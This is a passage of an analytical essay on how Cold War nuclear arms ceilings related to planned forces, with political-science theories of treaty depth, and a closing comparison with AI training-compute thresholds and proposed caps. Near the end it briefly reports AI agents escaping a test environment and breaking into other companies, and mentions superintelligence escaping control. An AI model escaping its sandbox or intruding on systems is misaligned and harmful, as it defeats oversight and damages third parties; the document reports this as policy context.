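Kissinger's prediction did badly in this first test. Moscow treated the existing ceiling as a settled bargain that a new president had no right to reopen. But the terms he proposed were so lopsided that Brezhnev would probably have refused them even without Vladivostok.

### SALT II and the step down to 2,250

When Vance and Gromyko met again in May, Gromyko complained that the Americans were still trying to change the balance struck at Vladivostok, according to the State Department. They agreed on a treaty lasting until 1985 and a shorter protocol for the issues they could not yet settle. The treaty Carter and Brezhnev signed two years later was much closer to Ford's numbers than to Carter's.

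The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) allowed each side 2,400 launchers when it came into force and 2,250 from 1 January 1981. It then set three limits, each inside the one before:

- 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles;
- 1,200 MIRVed missiles;
- 820 MIRVed ICBMs.

Carter had proposed a limit of 550 MIRVed ICBMs, the number the United States had. The treaty's limit of 820 left room for the whole Soviet programme. It also let Moscow keep all 308 of its heavy missiles, twice as many as Carter had proposed.

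By the 1978 count, the lower ceiling required the Soviet Union to remove 254 launchers, about a tenth of its force, and the United States to remove 34. The United States could have met its share by scrapping stored B-52s. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*, using a lower count of about 2,150 American launchers, reported that the Pentagon could add weapons.

SALT II gave Kissinger's argument some support. The Vladivostok terms left any reductions until after 1985, but SALT II lowered the launcher ceiling by 150 several years before that. It also froze the number of warheads on existing types of missile and allowed each side only one new type of ICBM. These limits did more to restrain future forces than the launcher ceiling did. The treaty also committed both governments to start negotiating further reductions promptly.

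### Seven years of partial observance

Carter sent SALT II to the Senate on 22 June 1979. Nineteen senators signed a letter raising serious concerns, and the administration was still looking for votes when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, which never resumed. Carter then said that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. President Reagan adopted much the same policy in 1982, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website.

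The two governments observed the limits they could meet without much sacrifice. The deadlines for dismantling Soviet launchers above 2,400 were to run from the day SALT II came into force, which it never did, and the Soviet Union did not make the later cut to 2,250 either. So the provision that came closest to disarmament had no effect. The MIRV limits had a slight effect, as the United States gave up one Poseidon submarine to comply with them.

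Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985 but kept to the limits until May 1986, when he announced that SALT would no longer guide American decisions. He said he did not expect much growth in American forces and would not deploy more launchers than the Soviet Union. In September 1990 the United States had 2,246 launchers and the Soviet Union 2,500, almost the same as in 1978. The Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBMs in both years. Neither side had rushed to build launchers once the ceiling lapsed, which suggests that by then the ceiling was preventing very few additional launchers.

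### START I

President George H. W. Bush and the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 launchers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads, and was the first treaty to limit the total number of strategic warheads. The real totals could exceed 6,000 because warheads were counted by fixed rules. Each type of missile counted as carrying a set number, and a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry.

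The table compares START I with the treaties before and after it. It gives each side's force shortly before signature, except for New START, whose figures are for February 2011, when it took effect. New START counted only deployed weapons, so its figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Limit | American force | Headroom | Soviet or Russian force | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II: 2,250 launchers | 2,284 | −34 | 2,504 | −254 |
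| START I: 1,600 launchers | 2,246 | −646 | 2,500 | −900 |
| START I: 6,000 warheads | 10,563 | −4,563 | 10,271 | −4,271 |
| New START: 700 launchers | 882 | −182 | 521 | +179 |
| New START: 1,550 warheads | 1,800 | −250 | 1,537 | +13 |

START I required both countries to cut their accountable warheads by more than 40 per cent. It also reduced Soviet heavy missiles from 308 to 154, almost exactly the number Carter had asked for 14 years earlier.

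The negotiating history suggests that SALT deserves some credit for the later cuts. In 1982, before Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union offered to reduce both sides to 1,800 launchers, a quarter below the Vladivostok ceiling and the lowest figure in the American proposal that Brezhnev had angrily rejected. The offer depended on the United States not putting new medium-range missiles in Europe. The United States deployed them, and the Soviet delegation suspended the talks in December 1983. Still, Moscow had been willing to negotiate down from the SALT total, as Kissinger had predicted.

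SALT also gave the START negotiators definitions and counting methods they could reuse. SALT II had defined an ICBM as a land-based missile with a range over 5,500 kilometres and set up an agreed count that both governments had to keep up to date. It also counted MIRVed missiles by type, a rule that Moscow had found hard to accept, as Gromyko reminded Vance in 1977. START I went further by assigning each type a number of warheads.

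Satellites could not check a limit on warheads, so START I relied on inspectors who could visit missile bases. Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection, which Moscow had refused for SALT, and revived the idea of deep cuts. In October 1986, three years before the Berlin Wall fell, he and Reagan agreed at Reykjavik on limits of 1,600 launchers and 6,000 warheads. The treaty's main limits therefore came from Gorbachev's change of policy and Reagan's interest in reductions, not from the end of the Cold War. The end of the Cold War probably helped those limits survive another five years of negotiation.

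### Whether the order of the treaties shows cause

The limits fell from 2,400 launchers to 2,250 and then to 1,600, but this is weak evidence that the early ceilings led to the later cuts. It concerns only one pair of countries, whose leaders, economies and relations all changed between the treaties. Gorbachev might have sought deep cuts even without the Vladivostok agreement.

Some of the deepest cuts of the period were in weapons that had never had a ceiling, which provide a rough comparison with those limited by SALT. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated all land-based medium-range missiles, including the SS-20, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. In the autumn of 1991 Bush and Gorbachev also announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons without negotiating a treaty.

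A prior ceiling was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deep cuts. The launcher ceiling existed for more than 16 years before START I without bringing about large reductions. The dates are still consistent with SALT having made START I quicker to negotiate, which seems likely given how much START I reused from SALT. Even the medium-range treaty used SALT II's 5,500 kilometres as its upper range limit. But nobody can say whether this saved six months or several years.

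The high ceilings also had a possible drawback that the list does not show. Much of what START I cut was growth that SALT had permitted. If Nixon and Brezhnev had banned MIRVs in 1970, the two countries would have had far fewer warheads to remove in 1991.

### The Moscow Treaty: a ceiling that followed plans downwards

In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. Russian President Vladimir Putin said Russia would make similar cuts but wanted a formal agreement. The Moscow Treaty, which they signed in May 2002, set its limit at the same range Bush had announced.

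The Moscow Treaty's limit required no cuts beyond those the United States had already planned. When the treaty was signed, the country had just under 6,000 warheads by START I's counting rules, far more than the limit allowed, but Bush had chosen the limit's range six months earlier. The treaty had no counting rules or inspections of its own, and its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day it was due to expire. By 2009 the United States was already down to about 2,200 warheads.

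The Vladivostok limit on MIRVed missiles was also close to an American plan, but that plan called for more weapons. In both cases the ceiling followed the plan, and the plan determined whether forces rose or fell. A ceiling near planned levels can therefore accompany either disarmament or a build-up. The Moscow Treaty did make it more awkward for a later president to reverse the cuts, at least until 2012.

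### New START: a ceiling with room to spare

New START, which replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, restored detailed counting rules and inspections. It gave both countries seven years to meet limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States started above both limits, while Russia was already below them because it had been retiring old Soviet missiles faster than it replaced them.

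Russia barely increased its launchers, which rose from 521 to 540 by September 2022, although critics of high ceilings would expect it to have filled the space. But its warhead count climbed to nearly 1,800 in 2016, well above the coming limit, before Russia reduced it in time for the February 2018 deadline. Some of the rise may have been temporary, because new submarines were entering service before older missiles left. Still, a limit that had required no Russian cut in 2011 apparently did require one a few years later. This is a better example of a loose ceiling becoming binding than anything in the SALT launcher counts, apart from the limit on Soviet submarines.

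The exchange of information broke down before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Moscow said it would stay within the numerical limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but Washington never formally answered.

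### Since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no treaty limit on their strategic weapons. The day before, the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound but intended to act with restraint. The podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Such a deal would have run out in August, and neither government has publicly committed to a numerical limit since. Without inspections or data exchanges, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether either side has exceeded the old limits.

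Putin's offer would have kept ceilings slightly above the forces both countries last declared. In September 2022 Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States had 1,420. Extending the limits would have required no cuts, but it would have stopped either side from putting stored warheads back on its missiles. In August 2026 Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had passed up the offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two governments were not holding talks on the subject. The headline, which means "how the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", resembles Dobrynin's complaint about Carter.

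The Kremlin's spokesman said in September that talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November a Russian-led military alliance expressed regret that Russia and the United States had not preserved the treaty's limits (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

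On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and their statement contained no steps towards limits. The only number emerged informally. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building. That would be a large American cut in return for a Chinese freeze, and Trump said it would be hard for him. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

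Equal ceilings would be even harder to set for the United States, Russia and China than they were at Vladivostok. China has more than 600 warheads in all, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). If all three accepted New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could deploy its whole stockpile and still add about 900 more. A common limit of 600 would require the United States and Russia to remove more than half of the warheads they had deployed in 2022. A freeze at current levels, like the one in 1972, would avoid both problems, but China would have to accept staying far behind the other two permanently.

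## Political science: why negotiated limits sit close to existing plans

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. Since the 1990s, political scientists have argued about whether this is because treaties restrain governments or because governments mostly sign treaties that require little change. Several have used SALT as a test. They give different reasons why ceilings end up close to planned forces, and the declassified records fit some better than others.

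### Depth and compliance

In the early 1990s, Abram and Antonia Chayes and other scholars observed that governments generally complied with treaties even though they rarely punished each other's violations, and inferred that punishment was mostly unnecessary. They blamed violations on vague wording, a lack of resources, and social or economic change more than on deliberate cheating.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom disputed this inference with a story about school orchestras. A school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras play just as accurately after losing three-quarters of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as governments can choose treaties that are easy to comply with.

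Downs and colleagues call a treaty's difficulty its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose that, without a treaty, country A would build 1,200 launchers and country B 1,500. The table compares two possible ceilings, each the same for both countries, with B cheating slightly on the lower one.

| | Ceiling of 1,500 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
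|---|---|---|
| Cut required of A | 0 | 200 |
| Cut required of B | 0 | 500 |
| Launchers A builds | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Launchers B builds | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Violation | none | B is 100 over |
| Launchers prevented | 0 | 600 |

A researcher who counted only violations would prefer the ceiling of 1,500, which prevented nothing.

To explain why governments choose shallow treaties, Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and can agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs again for a time. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Governments that cannot threaten much punishment will therefore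 agree to small cuts and comply with them.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty fits this argument. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

They found little depth in either SALT agreement. By their account, SALT II required significant cuts in launchers but still allowed 40 per cent more MIRVed ICBMs and 50 to 70 per cent more nuclear weapons overall. They considered START I deeper but were reluctant to rely on it, because the Soviet political system that would have built the missiles no longer existed.

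This judgement of SALT is broadly right, although the submarine limit probably did restrain the Soviet navy. The two countries added only some of the extra warheads that SALT II allowed. By Norris and Cochran's figures, their combined total grew by about a third between 1978 and 1985.

The idea that weak punishment leads to shallow limits explains the Vladivostok number less well. Satellites could count silos just as well under a ceiling of 2,000 as under one of 2,400. When Ford's advisers discussed lower ceilings in October 1974, they mainly doubted that Moscow would agree to them, not that it would comply. Ordinary bargaining explains the number better. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off, first identified by the economist Thomas Schelling, between the benefits two rivals share from a deal and each one's wish for the best terms. Moscow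 wanted to keep its missiles and Washington wanted an equal number, so a high ceiling satisfied both.

### Who signs, and what they refuse

Compliance can also be high because the governments that sign a treaty already intend to do what it requires. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied this possibility using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which members promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that governments that accepted the article tended to comply, but von Stein argued that the conditions that led them to accept it may also have made compliance easy. After adjusting statistically for these conditions, including ones researchers cannot observe directly, von Stein concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

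Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions. They also argued that a treaty can attract governments likely to comply and still restrain them after they join.

SALT involved only two countries, so nobody can repeat this analysis on it, but the offers Moscow refused are a rough substitute. The table compares equal launcher ceilings with the Soviet force, which had about 2,500 launchers from the mid-1970s to 1990.

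| Date | Proposed ceiling | Soviet cut required | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1974 | 2,200 | 300 | refused |
| November 1974 | 2,400 | 100 | accepted |
| March 1977 | 1,800–2,000 | 500–700 | refused |
| June 1979 | 2,250 | 250 | signed, but never made the cut |
| July 1991 | 1,600 | 900 | accepted |

In the 1970s the Soviet Union agreed to equal ceilings that required it to give up 250 launchers or fewer, and refused those that required 300 or more. The exact threshold means little because the other terms differed too, especially in 1977. But a government that accepts only ceilings near its existing force will almost always comply with them, so Soviet compliance is weak evidence that the launcher limits had much effect.

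The submarine limit supports Simmons and Hopkins's argument. It was probably close to the Soviet plan when Moscow agreed to it, but it seems to have become restrictive once the navy had newer submarines to deploy.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, is more pessimistic. Citing the strategist Colin Gray, it argues that it is a mistake to expect hostile governments to limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. The Soviet Union's agreement in START I to scrap half its heavy missiles looks like a counterexample. A supporter of Gray could answer that Gorbachev's government was no longer so hostile, but the theory becomes hard to test if any government that accepts a deep cut counts as friendly.

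### Limits that steer competition

The historian John Maurer gives a more deliberate reason for limits that spare a government's own programmes, which is to gain an advantage over a rival. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes this aim from disarmament and stability. Governments seeking disarmament try to reduce weapons and weaken the groups that promote them. Those seeking stability try to restrict weapons that reward striking first. Those seeking advantage try to hold back a rival where it is stronger, while leaving themselves free to compete where they are strong.

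Maurer worked mainly from the records of the ABM Treaty. In 1969 Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to build twelve missile-defence sites. That August the Senate approved money for the first phase of two sites, but only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard then began supporting a strict limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to the small number Congress would fund. In the summer of 1970 senators seemed more willing to pay for sites that would protect missile silos. By 1971 the Pentagon was asking for four American sites for every Soviet one.

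Laird and Packard decided how high the ceiling should be by estimating how much Congress would let them build, and changed their minds when the estimate changed. This is unusually direct evidence of how a limit can come to match a plan. Nixon eventually accepted equal numbers because he and Kissinger thought Moscow would not agree to anything else.

In *Competitive Arms Control*, Maurer extends the argument to SALT as a whole and concludes that a central purpose of the talks was to steer competition towards areas where the United States had an advantage. In a May 1969 memo to Nixon, Kissinger wrote that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Leaving MIRVs out of SALT I fits this aim.

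Maurer suggests that a rival may accept such a deal because each side gains a different advantage, or because each expects the future to favour it. Both explanations fit SALT I. The United States kept its lead in warheads and bombers, while the Soviet Union kept more launchers and larger missiles, to which it could later add MIRVs. Kieninger considers the American bet self-defeating, because Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs.

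Kissinger later gave somewhat more modest reasons in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He recalled that MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme with which the United States could answer the Soviet build-up, and that the administration doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones. He also wrote that the Soviets had ignored hints about discussing a MIRV ban, which is hard to reconcile with their own proposal for a ban in 1970.

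In *Arms Control Among Rivals* (2021), Maurer draws on this history to recommend that the United States avoid limiting technologies in which it has a decisive lead, seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and let rivals have the advantage in weapons it does not want to build. It may want to limit a technology it leads in later, once rivals begin to catch up. The United States followed this sequence with MIRVs, keeping them out of the 1972 agreement and seeking a ceiling after the Soviet Union began testing its own. But Maurer had studied SALT before making these recommendations, so their fit with SALT is not an independent test of them.

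The rules also fit the 2,400-launcher ceiling poorly, because Ford asked for the last 200 American launchers mainly to satisfy Congress, not for military advantage.

### Monitoring that helps an enemy

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that two rivals could save money by agreeing to stop an arms race, and could ease fears of cheating by letting each other inspect everything. They argue that countries often refuse such deals because inspectors also learn things that would be useful in a war.

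One example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To be sure that it had no banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him at the time, so this access could also have put him in danger. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had given up its weapons programmes, and American officials took this as a sign that it still had something to hide.

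In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country might secretly arm while a rival watches. If the rival relies on its own satellites and spies, and the two sides value the future almost as much as the present, a deal can last when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is what the two countries together gain from the deal, G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side measures the temptation to cheat.

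Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20 and k is 2. If success is worth 100 to the cheater, the rival needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If success is worth 50, about 6 per cent is enough.

Higher ceilings usually make cheating less valuable. A few hidden weapons could be decisive if the limit is zero, but would matter much less if each side has hundreds. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of 100 nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban. In his essay for Time, Kissinger similarly argued that tighter inspection permits smaller numbers. He recalled that in 1969 and 1970 officials had looked for the lowest limit at which nobody could hide a strategically significant violation.

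If monitoring is still too weak, the countries can add inspections, but only up to the point where what they reveal would tempt the rival to attack or build more weapons. Coe and Vaynman expect no deal if adequate inspections would have to go past that point.

In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with the freeze that the United States proposed in 1964. The earlier plan relied on extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately disliked. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to better satellites, which could monitor launchers without inspectors. But they note that the 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 it was ahead in launchers, which gave it a separate reason to accept a freeze.

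Their theory explains well why SALT limited launchers and not warheads, but not why the ceiling was 2,400 instead of 2,000.

### The case for shallow limits

Downs and colleagues do not object to shallow agreements in themselves, and accept that cooperation may begin with them. A shallow limit can also have effects that a simple measure of depth misses. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what a state would have done without a treaty from its position when it signed or from recent trends. Neither method captures what the state might have built out of fear.

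Suppose the United States would build 2,000 launchers if it expected the Soviet Union to stop at 2,400, but 2,600 if it expected the Soviet Union to build 3,300. A ceiling of 2,400 would prevent 600 American launchers, even though it is well above the American plan and even if Moscow never intended to build 3,300. This ceiling is deep by the strict definition, but someone who measured depth from existing forces or recent trends would probably call it shallow.

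This benefit is usually called predictability. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits later treaties, including New START, with stabilizing East–West competition and making it more predictable. The CIA's reviewers credited SALT's launcher limits with much the same effect.

Supporters also value the habit of negotiating. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, defended SALT II to senators partly on this ground. According to *The SALT Process*, he said SALT I had succeeded in "getting the process started" but had essentially failed to reduce offensive weapons. He told the senators each side had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972, which is close to Norris and Cochran's figures.

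Downs and colleagues doubt that habit alone leads to deeper agreements. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to stricter rules. Countries could block rulings against themselves until the World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, removed this veto. In arms control, START I combined deeper cuts with inspections. This supports Downs and colleagues only in part, because inspectors can detect cheating but not punish it. The National Institute for Public Policy adds that governments attached to the arms control process may overlook violations to protect it.

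### Schelling's objection to counting

Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, thought negotiators had lost sight of their purpose. He complained of a "shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers" in his winter 1985–86 essay *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?*, which the analyst Michael Krepon quotes in a 2013 Arms Control Wonk article of the same name. Schelling thought the ABM Treaty was the last success of arms control, and called the talks on offensive weapons "mostly mindless". He saw no convincing reason to prefer smaller numbers except to save money.

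He wanted each side to have reliable retaliatory weapons that the other could not destroy in a first strike and that were not themselves useful for one. This is different from wanting fewer weapons. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, each missile has three warheads, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. The attacker can destroy all 1,000 enemy silos with 667 missiles, or two-thirds of its force. If both sides cut their forces to 500, it needs 334 missiles, which is still two-thirds of its force, so a first strike is as attractive as before. But if both keep 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, the attacker needs 2,000 missiles, twice what it has, so a first strike becomes impractical even though neither side has removed any launchers.

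By this standard, the SALT ceilings would have been disappointing even if they had required large cuts. The limit on submarines probably restrained the Soviet Union most, and submarine missiles are the hardest to destroy in a first strike. The trade-in rule was better, because it encouraged Moscow to replace 209 old land-based missiles with missiles at sea.

Krepon agrees with Schelling that weapons aimed at an enemy's missiles are dangerous, but argues that the number of weapons still matters. In his view, it is a sign of whether nuclear dangers are growing or shrinking, and reductions help hold the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together.

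### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The sharpest disagreement about SALT is over MIRVs. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so wanting an advantage cannot by itself prevent a deal. Maurer's account suggests that it can. McCloy's committee thought the United States could monitor a ban on MIRV flight tests without inspectors, yet Nixon never offered a ban without them. This favours Maurer, at least on the American side. An intelligence assessment from early 1970 that the United States could not reliably detect Soviet MIRV tests would favour Coe and Vaynman, particularly if Nixon had relied on it.

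To test Downs and colleagues' argument about punishment, historians would need records of what each government expected to do if the other cheated. If Soviet or American officials rejected a lower ceiling because they had no good response to a violation, the argument would explain the 2,400 ceiling better than the available minutes suggest.

To tell whether the submarine limit forced the Soviet Union to retire submarines early, historians would need Soviet naval plans for the 1980s as well as those from around 1971. If the later plans kept the first Y-class submarines in service until 1990, the limit probably forced their withdrawal. If the navy had always intended to retire them early, the best example of a restrictive SALT limit would be much weaker.

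The argument for predictability depends on Pentagon planning papers from before and after Vladivostok. If planners asked for fewer weapons once they could assume 2,400 Soviet launchers instead of as many as 3,300, the ceiling restrained the United States as well. Any effect on launchers was probably small, because the American force stayed close to its planned size. The effect on warheads could have been larger, since planners needed enough of them to target Soviet silos.

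## AI training limits compared with planned training runs

The best-known laws that mention the size of AI training runs require developers to report, test or publish something once a run passes a certain size, but they do not forbid larger runs. Researchers have proposed maximum sizes, including one far below the size of runs companies already carry out. In 2026 several company heads called for slower development without naming a maximum. SALT is a useful comparison for these proposals, but the comparison has to account for training runs growing about fivefold a year.

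### How training compute is counted

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train a model. It depends on the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 100,000 of them run for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

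Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, shows that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI could identify by July 2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier.

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so there have probably been larger runs since Grok 4, the largest known. If growth stayed on trend after Grok 4, the largest run in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4.

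### Triggers and caps

All four rules in the table are triggers, sizes above which a developer must do something, such as notify a regulator, test the model or apply for a licence. None is a cap, a size above which nobody may train a model. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the largest models from OpenAI and Google in 2023.

| Rule | Trigger (FLOP) | Largest known run when set | Largest known run now |
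|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4), a fifth of the trigger | 5 times the trigger |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini Ultra), 5 times the trigger | 50 times the trigger |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4), 5 times the trigger | 5 times the trigger |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4), 5 times the trigger | 5 times the trigger |

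President Joe Biden's executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. It was the only one of the four with a threshold above every known run. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, around the time the first models known to exceed 10^26 operations appeared, so it had little chance to apply to any run.

The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, and report serious incidents. The California and New York laws place their main duties on large companies, which must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

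Both supporters and developers now want more than this. In September 2026, the sponsors of three state laws called recent cases of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that publishing safety practices is no longer enough. The company's proposed federal framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover very large developers whose models could cause catastrophes. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply above 10^25 FLOP and let a government agency block risky models. The agency could stop a particular model, but the threshold would still be only a trigger, since a developer whose model passed could train as large a model as it liked.

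As training compute grows, a threshold that is moderate as a reporting trigger could be severe as a cap. A trigger set above every current run applies to nobody at first, then to the leading developers, and later to dozens of smaller ones, but each of them can comply by doing the paperwork and the tests. A cap at the same level also has no effect at first, but once the leading developers reach it, they have to stop increasing the size of their training runs.

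### A cap far below current runs

Proposals for a cap go back at least to 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published it in November 2025.

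The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put runs above 10^22 under supervision. The ban's threshold is one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and falls between the levels of GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). People could keep using existing models that are safe. None of the SALT ceilings required a cut nearly as large. The deepest cut Moscow accepted under an equal launcher ceiling was 36 per cent, in 1991, while a developer that wanted to repeat Grok 4's run would have to cut its compute by 99.8 per cent.

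In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said the number is so low because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous. He compared continuing AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty as a solution to a coordination problem in which each country gains from more capable AI up to the point where a superintelligence escapes control, which benefits no country.

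A low cap is also hard to check. At the speeds above, about 290 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 100 days, and a company could keep that many chips in one large room. MIRI's draft therefore relies on tracking chips and verifying what their owners do with them. Breaking a cap of 10^28 in 100 days would take about 2.9 million chips, more than the largest known data centre holds. Kissinger's rule that tighter inspection permits smaller numbers applies especially strongly here, because evidence gathered from outside a building may be enough to check a very high cap but is almost useless for checking a low one.

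*AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes other ways to choose a limit. Governments could freeze each company at its current level, or let the others catch up with the leader and then stop everyone. The first option resembles the 1972 freeze and the second the equal ceilings of 1974. The post argues for a limit that would keep even a skilled, well-funded team at least some minimum time away from building a gravely dangerous system. Such a limit addresses the risk more directly than a cap on the number of operations, but someone would have to estimate how long a team they could not observe would need. American analysts did badly at a similar task when they tried to predict Soviet forces.

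### The 2026 debate over pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for a slower pace now. Their statement would have left every company's training plans unchanged.

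A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training and that developers might have to pace AI so that society could prepare.

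Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, but he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators working inside each company to confirm that they did. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation and called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

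Two of the principles could constrain development. One, as Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI*, would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up with their abilities. The other would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest.

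The postponement is one of the few restraints in this debate that can be compared with a plan. If a developer's training runs grow fivefold a year and it never makes up a six-week delay, its largest run at any later date will be about 17 per cent smaller than planned. The ceiling of 2,400 would have required the Soviet Union to give up a smaller share, 4 per cent of its launchers. But Anthropic set the delay itself, calls it an experiment, and can make it up later by training faster.

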